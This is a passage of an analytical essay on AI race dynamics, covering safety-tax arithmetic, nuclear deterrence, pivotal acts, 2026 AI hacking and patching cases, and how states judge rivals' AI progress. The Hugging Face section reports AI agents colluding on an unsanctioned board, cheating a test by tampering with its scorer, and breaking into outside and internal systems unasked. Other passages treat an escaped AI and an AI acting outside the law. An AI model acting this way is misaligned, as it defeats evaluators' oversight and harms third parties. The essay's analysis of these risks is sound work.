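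The number of months until the rival catches up equals the careful project's lead in months divided by the fraction of its speed that it gives up. Here the lead is 6 months and the project runs 20% slower than its rival, so the rival catches up after 6 / 0.2 = 30 months. The table gives the results for some other cases.

| Speed given up for safety | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
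| 5% | 60 | 120 | 240 |
| 10% | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| 20% | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| 50% | 6 | 12 | 24 |

By the time the rival draws level, after thirty months, its AI would be about 1,000 times as capable as it was at the start. The careful project could be in trouble long before then. If defending takes twice as much capability as attacking, the project's margin runs out after 15 months, and if it takes four times as much, the project has no margin to begin with.

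Resources can make up for a lot of lost speed. Suppose that, instead of a six-month lead, the careful side has 99 times its rival's resources, as in Christiano's example, and that resources are as useful as capability. It then starts more than six and a half doublings ahead and, at the same 20% tax, stays ahead for about eight years.

Some safety measures set a project back once rather than slowing it permanently. A two-month pause for testing cuts a six-month lead to four months and leaves it there. A developer might also run its finished AI at half its capability, perhaps because it does not trust the system with certain tools. The project then loses the time it takes capability to double. If that is a month, it loses a month of its lead, but if it is a year, a project with a six-month lead would fall behind.

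The calculation leaves out a lot. Capability is not a single quantity, and nobody knows what an AI "64 times as capable" could do to an opponent. Growth may not be steady, since better AI could speed up AI research and let the leader pull further ahead without extra effort. A rival that steals the leader's model closes the gap at once. Safety work might have benefits that partly offset the tax, as Brundage once suggested, and the tax could then be small. The calculation also assumes that the careful project stays careful as its rival catches up, which the models of racing give plenty of reason to doubt.

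### Whether any lead could overcome nuclear weapons

A country that is losing an AI race may still have nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI could lead to superweapons that upset the balance between nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues write that analysts worry AI might find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible a missile defence that lets nothing through.

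Fearon's essay is mainly a reply to claims like these. A country can use nuclear weapons on an enemy's population without first defeating its army, so the size of its own army and economy matters much less than it used to. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which strength and skill decide the winner, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. On this view, even explosive economic growth would not let the leader in AI conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

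The leader would need to destroy its rival's weapons before they could be used or stop nearly all of them from arriving. To destroy them, it would have to hit submarines, launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps. If 1,000 steps all had to work and each was 99.9% reliable, the operation would have a 37% chance of success. The leader could allow for some failures, but it could not know how reliable each step was without a realistic test.

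Decoys and randomly chosen hiding places would make the task even harder. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where anti-submarine forces couldn't reach them.

An attacker might try to hack its rival's nuclear command system instead. Fearon expects the effects to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to bomb the rival or overthrow its government. Countries can also isolate these systems from outside networks more strictly than they do now, and use printed tables of random codes to protect the signals they still have to send.

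Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys multiply the number of objects the defence must track. A country could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory instead of using missiles. Russia's worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Some countermeasures would be dangerous in themselves, such as Fearon's example of missiles that need no contact with their commanders after launch.

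He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, although he suspects the country would then have bigger problems than nuclear weapons. He also complains that if people are free to assume AGI can do anything physics allows, the possible threats are endless and there is no way to protect against them.

Fearon makes a strong case against an easy conquest, but the countermeasures he describes, such as hiding more submarines or rebuilding a command network, could take years. A country might not notice the danger soon enough. The attacker would also face delays, because even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories and trained crews before it can be used. A project with a six-month lead would probably have to stay ahead for several years before it could launch a disarming strike.

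Nuclear weapons are also of little use against an AI that has escaped control. They deter governments because governments have cities to lose, but an escaped AI might have copies in many countries, including the one trying to deter it. Fearon says he has no considered view on AIs that act on their own. He is most worried about individuals and small groups using AGI to make biological or chemical weapons, and a nuclear arsenal does not reliably deter them either.

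### Stopping rivals before they succeed

If a safe project's lead will eventually run out, and even a better AI cannot defend against everything, the project may be tempted to stop its rivals while it is still ahead. Eliezer Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expects that two years after the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. The leader's good behaviour does not solve this problem, because any of the five might be careless.

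Yudkowsky therefore thinks someone must use AI to carry out a "pivotal act". A participant in the online discussion *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* explains that the term usually means an act that ends the period of acute danger, after which nobody can suddenly kill everyone with an AGI or a bioweapon. Yudkowsky's standard example is an AI that burns all the world's graphics processors. He offers it as a rough guide to how much power a pivotal act would take and does not advocate doing it.

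*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a gentler version. Its author hopes that the people who first control AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium on building more. To win over other governments, they would promise to share the benefits widely. They would use their own AGI to enforce the ban, with as little force as possible.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that a project harms itself by planning to shut down all the others, even without violence. Its staff start to suspect that some colleagues will not go through with the plan, and the team becomes hard to manage. If the project builds a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut it down or defend themselves, and may act rashly. Competitors that learn of the plan also have less reason to trust the project and more reason to race against it.

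Critch does not deny that humanity may need to change course. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argues that many people and institutions could bring about the change through separate acts. This would take more coordination but involve less extreme risks. According to a commenter on the follow-up, Yudkowsky responded that even Critch's own example, an "AI immune system", would include steps far outside what is politically acceptable today.

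Others object that heroic interventions seldom solve complicated problems. *Pivotal acts means something specific* replies that this is a very general rule, and that people who rely on it too heavily will not notice exceptions. That may be a fair reply to the general objection, but it does not address Critch's concern about how a project and its rivals would behave once the project had such a plan.

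The Existential Risk Observatory argues that governments with enough political support can already block AI projects before deployment. Without that support, blocking a project would be illegal, so a law-abiding AI could not do it either. A pivotal act therefore needs either government backing or an AI willing to break the law, and many people would not call such an AI safe.

Several well-meaning projects that can each act alone also pose a danger. Suppose a pivotal act would be a disaster. Six projects consider it independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding it is a good idea. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 47%. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act for everyone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the act, and that member is the most likely to have overestimated its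 value.

The risk is lower if the projects tend to make the same mistakes, or if each agrees not to act without the others, though rivals in a race are unlikely to agree to that. The same arithmetic supports Yudkowsky's original worry. If six projects each have a 10% chance of releasing a catastrophic AI, there is again a 47% chance that at least one does.

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression* describes a pivotal act by a friendly AI as "essentially world conquest". A rival government that agreed, and thought a foreign project was close to being able to carry one out, would have a reason to attack the project first, even if it believed everything the project said about safety.

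## What AI hacking and AI-assisted defence show so far

Nobody has yet seen one powerful AI try to contain another. Hacking is the closest existing case, because attackers and defenders both already use AI and researchers can count some of the results. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of hacking, a defender becomes safe by finding and fixing nearly all the flaws in its software. In 2026 AI made flaws much easier to find, but fixing them did not speed up as much.

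### A model too good at hacking to release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other organisations that could use it to secure important software. Anthropic (2026) wrote that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

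An attacker has to find a weakness in the code and then exploit it, which means working out how to use it to make the software do something its owner would forbid. The evidence for a leap in AI ability is much stronger for exploiting weaknesses than for finding them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of them of exploitation, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people thought the two models were equally good, partly because testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because several of the tests were too easy to show a difference.

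The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations also rose, to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. The heavily audited data-transfer software curl is a useful check because its developers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

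*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to the journalist Tom Quinn, however, the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. That question matters more for rival AI projects, because they have strong reasons to defend themselves well.

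### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although OpenAI had not asked them to.

OpenAI let three outside investigators examine what the agents had done. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from the nonprofit Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days' work at OpenAI, and Greenblatt (2026) published a summary under the same title. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test. This cheating led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about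 700 agents joined, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how far the intrusion went, so the incident shows little about what AI can do to a well-defended target. It is better evidence that a large attack can start without anyone ordering it. If agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese one in the same way, the Chinese government would have to decide whether it was sabotage, and would find it hard to tell whether a US denial was true.

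The incident also complicates the hope that a careful developer can rely on its AI to defend it against hostile AI from outside, because the developer needs to know that its own AI will not attack it. OpenAI told the investigators, according to Greenblatt, that its agents had begun sharing messages on unapproved boards during training as early as May, and that their intrusion into the company's own systems went on after 13 July.

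### What defenders did with their head start

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that, six weeks after the project's launch, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Progress was slower with open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows its progress by 22 May.

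| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview flagged a flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| Security researchers checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported it to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers fixed it | 75 |

The stages do not follow one another exactly, because some maintainers asked for unchecked reports. Still, only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported had been fixed when it made this early count. Finders conventionally give maintainers 90 days before making a flaw public, and most of that time had yet to pass. The count also missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. But Anthropic acknowledged that writing fixes was a bottleneck, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly to give them more time.

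Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula shows how much fixing the flaws matters. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find 90 of them. If the defender fixes all 90 it found, the attacker can expect to have 9 usable flaws left. If the defender has fixed only 14% of them, the attacker can expect to have about 79, not many fewer than the 90 it would have if the defender had found none.

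A head start might not last long enough to clear the backlog. Epoch AI estimates that a developer exactly on the trend would match Mythos Preview in November 2026, about seven months after its release. At the low end of the confidence interval, it would take three months, about the same as the 90 days maintainers usually get to fix a reported flaw.

Both leading companies have since put more effort into repairs. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a scheme that pairs AI with human engineers to help maintainers, and noted that "discovery alone does not protect users". Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* promised that the company would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

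### Between finding a flaw and installing the fix

Known bugs can go unfixed for a long time, as happened with PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), researchers noticed several bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because they did not think anyone could exploit them. In 2026 the security company Calif, with help from AI, showed that attackers could, and privately warned the foundation that maintains PHP. Skill at exploiting flaws can therefore also help defenders learn which known bugs are dangerous.

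The emergency fix came out on 21 October. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that governments and companies took websites offline while they installed it. OpenAI, which helped with the research, said that as far as it knew, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Even so, attempts to exploit the flaws began on 17 October, four days before the fix, and mass activity began shortly after its release, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026).

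Publishing a fix also creates a danger, because attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. Google has reported that hackers now use AI to do this, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anyone slow to install the fix is then worse off than before. Many servers also run old versions of PHP, and Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that versions 8.1 and earlier will get no official fix. Even so, Whittaker judged by the end of October that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks, and the private warning seems to have helped a good deal.

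Organisations have a legitimate reason to delay a fix, since it can break the system it is meant to protect. Former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can cause more outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

He was writing after a week of outages. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, they hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network failure at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide halt to flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, blames decades of underinvestment.

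Only the NSA's outage has a reported link to the PHP flaws. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart properly after the agency installed fixes. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources who said the same. The trouble on the agency's classified internal network lasted three days (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*).

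AI's role is less certain. Matishak (2026) reported during the outage, in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, that it was unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw. If it was one of the October flaws, as Clayton implied, AI had helped to expose it. The NSA spoke only of scheduled routine maintenance, so it is also unclear how much haste contributed to the failure.

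### Proving that software is safe

Defenders could be less rushed if their software had fewer flaws. Formal verification means writing a computer-checkable mathematical proof that a program has a certain property. It used to be slow, and verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

AI suits this work because its mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, trustworthy program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones, so the AI has to try again.

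The verification company Galois, in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, expects AI to make verification dramatically faster and cheaper. It cites AI systems that have helped solve long-standing mathematical problems and have converted proofs that won the Fields Medal, a top mathematics prize, into a form that a computer can check. It argues that proofs about software could then end the race to fix one flaw after another. Galois sells this kind of work, but the reasoning is sound, because if a proof rules out a whole type of flaw, an attacker gains nothing by getting better at searching for it.

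Each proof covers only what it states, though. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size does not cover larger inputs, and it would not stop someone with a stolen password. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* identifies widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines as the lower-risk opportunity, and recommends other measures for larger programs and for anyone who needs protection soon. Users must also install the verified version, so protection is again delayed until they do.

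### Where to put a limited defence

Even a defender with good tools has to choose what to protect first. In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explored this choice in a game with members of two House of Representatives committees. The game, described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, was set in an imagined crisis over Taiwan in 2027. The members played the United States, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China.

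Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The American team set up its defences first, and the agent responded. When the Americans spread their tokens widely, the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days. When they protected the main transport hubs, it attacked ports again, along with the commercial services around them. In the last round it switched to undefended logistics software.

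Under these rules, defending every target takes many more tokens than winning one. Suppose the defender has 30 tokens and puts three on each of the ten targets. An attacker that can see this needs only six tokens to win a target. To hold all ten against six tokens, the defender would need four on each, or 40 in total. If the attacker had 12 tokens, the defender would need 100.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model, the defender eventually catches up because only so many troops fit at one point on the border. The defender in the token game gets no such help if an attacker can put everything it has on one target. It is unclear which model is closer to real cyberattacks, and a single game against legislators can't settle that. CSIS also uses the exercise to argue that Congress should pay for more games like it. But the pattern of attackers moving to whatever the defender has left exposed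 doesn't depend on the exact rules.

### What carries over to rival AI projects

An AI company is better placed to fix flaws than a volunteer maintainer because it can update its own code without waiting for anyone. Businesses that scanned their own software with a public Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to Anthropic, while open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the serious flaws reported to them. A careful project could therefore probably secure itself much faster than it could secure its country's hospitals and ports, which a hostile AI would target if it wanted money, computers or a hostage.

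Defenders got a head start in 2026 because the leading developer chose to give them one. A hostile project with the same lead would have kept its discoveries secret, and the first sign of its new ability might have been an attack. The public record probably also omits the best state hackers, since governments rarely disclose successful operations. The mild outcome of the PHP emergency is therefore a poor guide to how a contest between governments would go.

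Software is also unusually easy to repair. Once someone has written a fix, the developers can send it to every machine at almost no cost. A vaccine against an engineered virus would need trials, factories and people willing to take it, and until it was available, even a perfect understanding of the virus would protect nobody. Fixing software also doesn't protect against physical attack, since a data centre with flawless code still stops working if someone bombs it or cuts off its electricity.

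## How well a state can judge a rival's progress

A government considering sabotage has to judge how close its rival is to a dangerous system. It can observe buildings, power supplies and published research fairly easily, but it will have much more trouble finding out what an unreleased model can do or what the rival government plans to do with it.

### Data centres, power and chips

Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of chips, which use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published by AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja point out that developers cannot easily put data centres this large and hot underground. Anyone who can buy satellite images can look for them.

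Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing capacity for the research group Epoch AI. They began with the cooling equipment, because the number, type and size of the cooling units indicate how much heat a building can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can use. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The north zone's buildings have few cooling towers, so they probably don't contain powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones have enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

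Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite is taking the picture. They concluded that three of the four buildings were in use and expected the fourth to start up by December.

Satellite images can't show which chips are inside a building, so the chip count relies on estimates of Huawei's sales and assumes that a chip goes into use four months after Huawei sells it. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C does about 76% as much work as Nvidia's H100, the usual unit of comparison. Together, the chips are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

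Even a rough estimate is enough to show that Horinger is much smaller than SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity, and would still have about eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of the interval. But American officials could not tell from this estimate whether Horinger could carry out a training run that needed 100,000 H100s.

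Construction also gives some warning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, and mentions an unconfirmed report that the campus could eventually have up to 50 buildings. If Huawei builds them, satellite images will show the construction.

A country's total computing capacity is harder to estimate than a single site's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate where the world's AI chips are. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips each company makes by the performance per chip, and conclude that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

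Chinese companies also rent chips from foreign cloud providers, and nobody outside the industry seems to know how many. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. ServerNews, a Russian technology site citing the South China Morning Post, reports about 1 million for 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027 (*Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026). Even the lowest of these figures is eight times the capacity of Horinger, so an analyst who counted only buildings in China could miss most of the compute available to Chinese developers.

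The United States could learn more about China's access to computing power by requiring American cloud companies to identify their customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends such a rule and expresses hope that the government already has a good secret estimate.

A state also has a hard time telling what a rival is using its chips for. Huawei's documents describe servers that can either train large models or run finished ones for customers, and a satellite image looks much the same in both cases.

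### Published work and released models

A state can learn about a rival's progress when the rival's researchers publish papers, change jobs or speak at conferences. It can also learn something when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Silence is weaker evidence in AI, because companies also keep their methods secret for commercial reasons.

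A released model is better evidence because outsiders can test it. Leading Chinese developers increasingly let anyone download their models, so American analysts can examine them closely. But a release shows only the minimum that a developer can do. For more than seven months in 2026, Google released no new proprietary model above its smaller Flash class. On an index of general ability used in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's previous larger model scored 30 and its newer Flash model scored 41. Gemini 4 Argon, released on 30 September, scored 53, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An observer who relied on released models would have put Google well behind OpenAI until that day.

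Google had a commercial reason to show its new model to customers. A secret government project would have no such reason, and even a company may hold a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Capability can also rise without a matching rise in visible resources. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, with much less money and infrastructure than American companies used for their leading models. Its developers partly credited better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that R1 had surprised them, which suggests that American intelligence agencies had given them little warning.

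Suppose a developer at Horinger found a way to train models with a quarter of the compute. The site could then do the work of 324,000 H100s, or about 28% of what Colossus 2 can do, up from 7%. Satellite images would look the same. The developer would need a fourteenfold improvement to match Colossus 2, and a larger one if the Americans made the same discovery.

Some of the surprise at DeepSeek's success, though, came from people not reading what was already public. A month before it released R1, the company had published a long technical report on the model R1 was built on.

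### Unreleased models and intentions

A state that feared an intelligence recursion would want to know how much a rival's AI was speeding up the rival's research. Even people inside a company may give conflicting answers. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. On 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

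These statements may be less contradictory than they look. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors, whereas an intelligence recursion would run without people. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop could run on its own. AI might also speed up parts of the research without shortening the whole project much. If it did a fifth of the work ten times faster and the rest took as long as before, the project would still take 82% of the original time.

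The two statements also had different purposes. One was part of a safety assessment, while the other helped explain a successful run of product launches. A Chinese analyst who had only the October report might see no urgent danger, while one who had only the interview might conclude the opposite.

Intentions are even harder to judge, because a government can change its plans for a data centre much faster than it can build one. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that private companies lead much of the most advanced work and often follow different timetables from their governments. A foreign government could therefore mistake a business decision for national policy.

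### Arnold's objections and the reply

Arnold thinks problems like these are a serious weakness in MAIM, the proposed system of deterrence by sabotage. A state has to distinguish dangerous projects from harmless ones early enough to sabotage only the dangerous ones. He identifies four difficulties.

States may watch the wrong things. Compute, chips and data centres are easy to count, but new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter as much. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China was about to pull ahead. It might also miss a new design that did put China ahead.

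Progress could also be too fast to follow. A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before its rivals understood what had happened. A government that feared this would have to choose between waiting for better information and attacking without it. Its rival would know this and might attack first.

A rival's progress is harder to judge when it has many projects. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, and more in allied countries. Some are spread over several sites. He thinks China has the easier task for now, because American companies guard their secrets poorly, while Chinese companies have close ties to a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance.

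Finally, spying can cause a crisis. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed about two weeks later. Spying on AI projects would create the same danger, and Arnold expects each side to respond with more secrecy and perhaps disinformation. A leading project that feared sabotage would have good reason to make its progress look slower than it was.

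Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they reply that these problems come from the development of superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Governments would still spy on one another and worry about what they had missed. Hendrycks and Khoja also think there would probably be time to react, since in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They want rivals to talk to each other and eventually agree on inspections.

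MAIM's defenders are right that it did not create the problem of judging a rival's progress. But a mistaken estimate does more harm when a government has a sabotage plan ready and has promised to use it. Their answer about speed relies on forecasts of something that has never happened. Arnold's worry about the number of projects seems less pressing for the moment, because only a few sites are on the scale of Colossus 2. It would become more pressing if better algorithms let smaller sites compete.

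### Spying and stealing

Spying on an AI project can show a state how far its rival has got, and it can also give that state the rival's technology. For most weapons, these are fairly separate, since a state can learn about a missile from photographs without acquiring one. With AI, the best way to find out what an unreleased model can do is to copy its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run it. A state that does this also has the model itself, which removes much of the rival's lead.

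Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project who spied for the Soviet Union, told Moscow how the American work was going. He also passed on details of the bomb's design, which the first Soviet bomb largely copied.

A company that finds an intruder in its network may not know whether the intruder came to read progress reports, steal weights or prepare to damage the system. A government that spies on a rival only to reassure itself can therefore appear to be preparing to steal from or attack that rival.

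Most writers on security at American AI companies think it is too weak to keep out a determined state. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in the "Lock down the labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) that laboratories were "barely able to defend against scriptkiddies" (amateurs who use other people's hacking tools). Brundage, in a 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, found the leading companies far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers. Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most laboratories "remarkably lax".

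RAND defines five levels of security for AI developers. The highest, SL5, should protect against the most capable states even when they make an attack a top priority. *Implications of the AI security gap* points out that some of the equipment RAND recommends for SL5 does not exist yet. RAND also recommends strict limits on who supplies a laboratory's software, which would be difficult because researchers use so many outside programs. AI Lab Watch reports that Anthropic ultimately plans to protect its weights from states but does not seem to be on track to do so by 2027.

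*Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and model weights, describes a theft at Google, which has a good reputation for security. An engineer took more than 500 documents on chip design. He did not take a model, but the case shows how much an employee can steal without breaking in.

Much of this evidence is from 2024 and 2025, and several of the writers were campaigning for better security, so they had reason to stress weaknesses in it. Companies may have improved their security since then, partly by using AI to find flaws in their own software. But in July 2026, OpenAI's own agents compromised some of the company's infrastructure. The agents started from inside the company, so the incident does not prove that a foreign intelligence service could get in, though it suggests that the internal barriers may have been weak.

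A lack of reported thefts would not be very reassuring either. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suggests that a state might get only one chance to steal a model, because laboratories would tighten security after a known theft. He would not be surprised, though, if it got many chances. If chances are scarce, a state has reason to save its best methods for an especially valuable model.

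Better security might also encourage racing. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that if the loser can steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and countries have less reason to race. Strong security would make a lead last longer and so raise the value of winning. The post presents this only as a plausible effect and does not conclude that laboratories should stay insecure. Weak security could also let a less careful rival obtain a stolen model.

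A state that stole a model would still have to run it on its own chips. If China stole an American model and ran it on all of Horinger, the Americans could run about 14 copies on Colossus 2 for every copy China ran, assuming the model worked equally well on both kinds of chip. Brundage expects this shortage of compute to be the main limit on other states that steal American models.

### How often an alarm would be false

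Suppose American analysts think there is a 5% chance that China is close to a dangerous breakthrough. Their warning system detects 80% of real breakthroughs and raises a false alarm in 10% of the cases where there is none. If the alarm goes off, there is about a 30% chance that the breakthrough is real.

In a hypothetical 1,000 situations like this one, China is close to a breakthrough in 50, and the system detects 40 of those. It also raises a false alarm in 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are true, so a state that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about 70% of the time.

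The result depends heavily on what the analysts believed beforehand and on how often the system raises false alarms. The detection rate is 80% throughout the table.

| Chance of a breakthrough before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is true, with 10% false alarms | Chance that the alarm is true, with 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 29% |
| 5% | 30% | 68% |
| 20% | 67% | 91% |
| 50% | 89% | 98% |

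Reducing false alarms helps much more here than catching more breakthroughs. If the prior chance of a breakthrough is 5% and the false alarm rate is 10%, only 34% of alarms would be correct, even with a system that never missed a breakthrough.

Two officials can also reasonably disagree after seeing the same alarm. One who thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance that China was close should raise that to 7%, while one who started at 20% should raise it to 67%.

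A second alarm from an independent source would raise the 30% in the example to 77%. But if both sources relied on the same informant, the second alarm would add nothing.

These rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. No country has yet come close to an AI breakthrough that would let it dominate the others, so analysts have no past cases from which to measure how often they would miss one.

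### Past mistakes

Governments have misjudged their rivals' weapons in both directions, even when the weapons were easier to recognise than an AI breakthrough.

Fear of a German atomic bomb helped to drive the Manhattan Project during the Second World War. But the German programme stayed small after 1942, when officials decided that it could not produce a bomb in time to affect the war. In November 1944, an Allied scientific mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, but the project continued.

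The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) made the opposite mistake in 1949. It thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August. The agency repeated its estimate on 20 September, three weeks after the test, although American aircraft had already picked up radioactive debris from the explosion.

The supposed missile gap of the late 1950s was another overestimate. Satellite photographs did a lot to correct it, because a long-range missile needs a large launch site that analysts can find and count. Analysts can learn a great deal about a rival's compute from photographs of its data centres, but they can't correct a mistake about its algorithms that way.

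Western agencies first underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes and later overestimated them. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was more advanced than the agencies had thought. In 2002, American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Analysts were perhaps too determined not to repeat their earlier underestimate.

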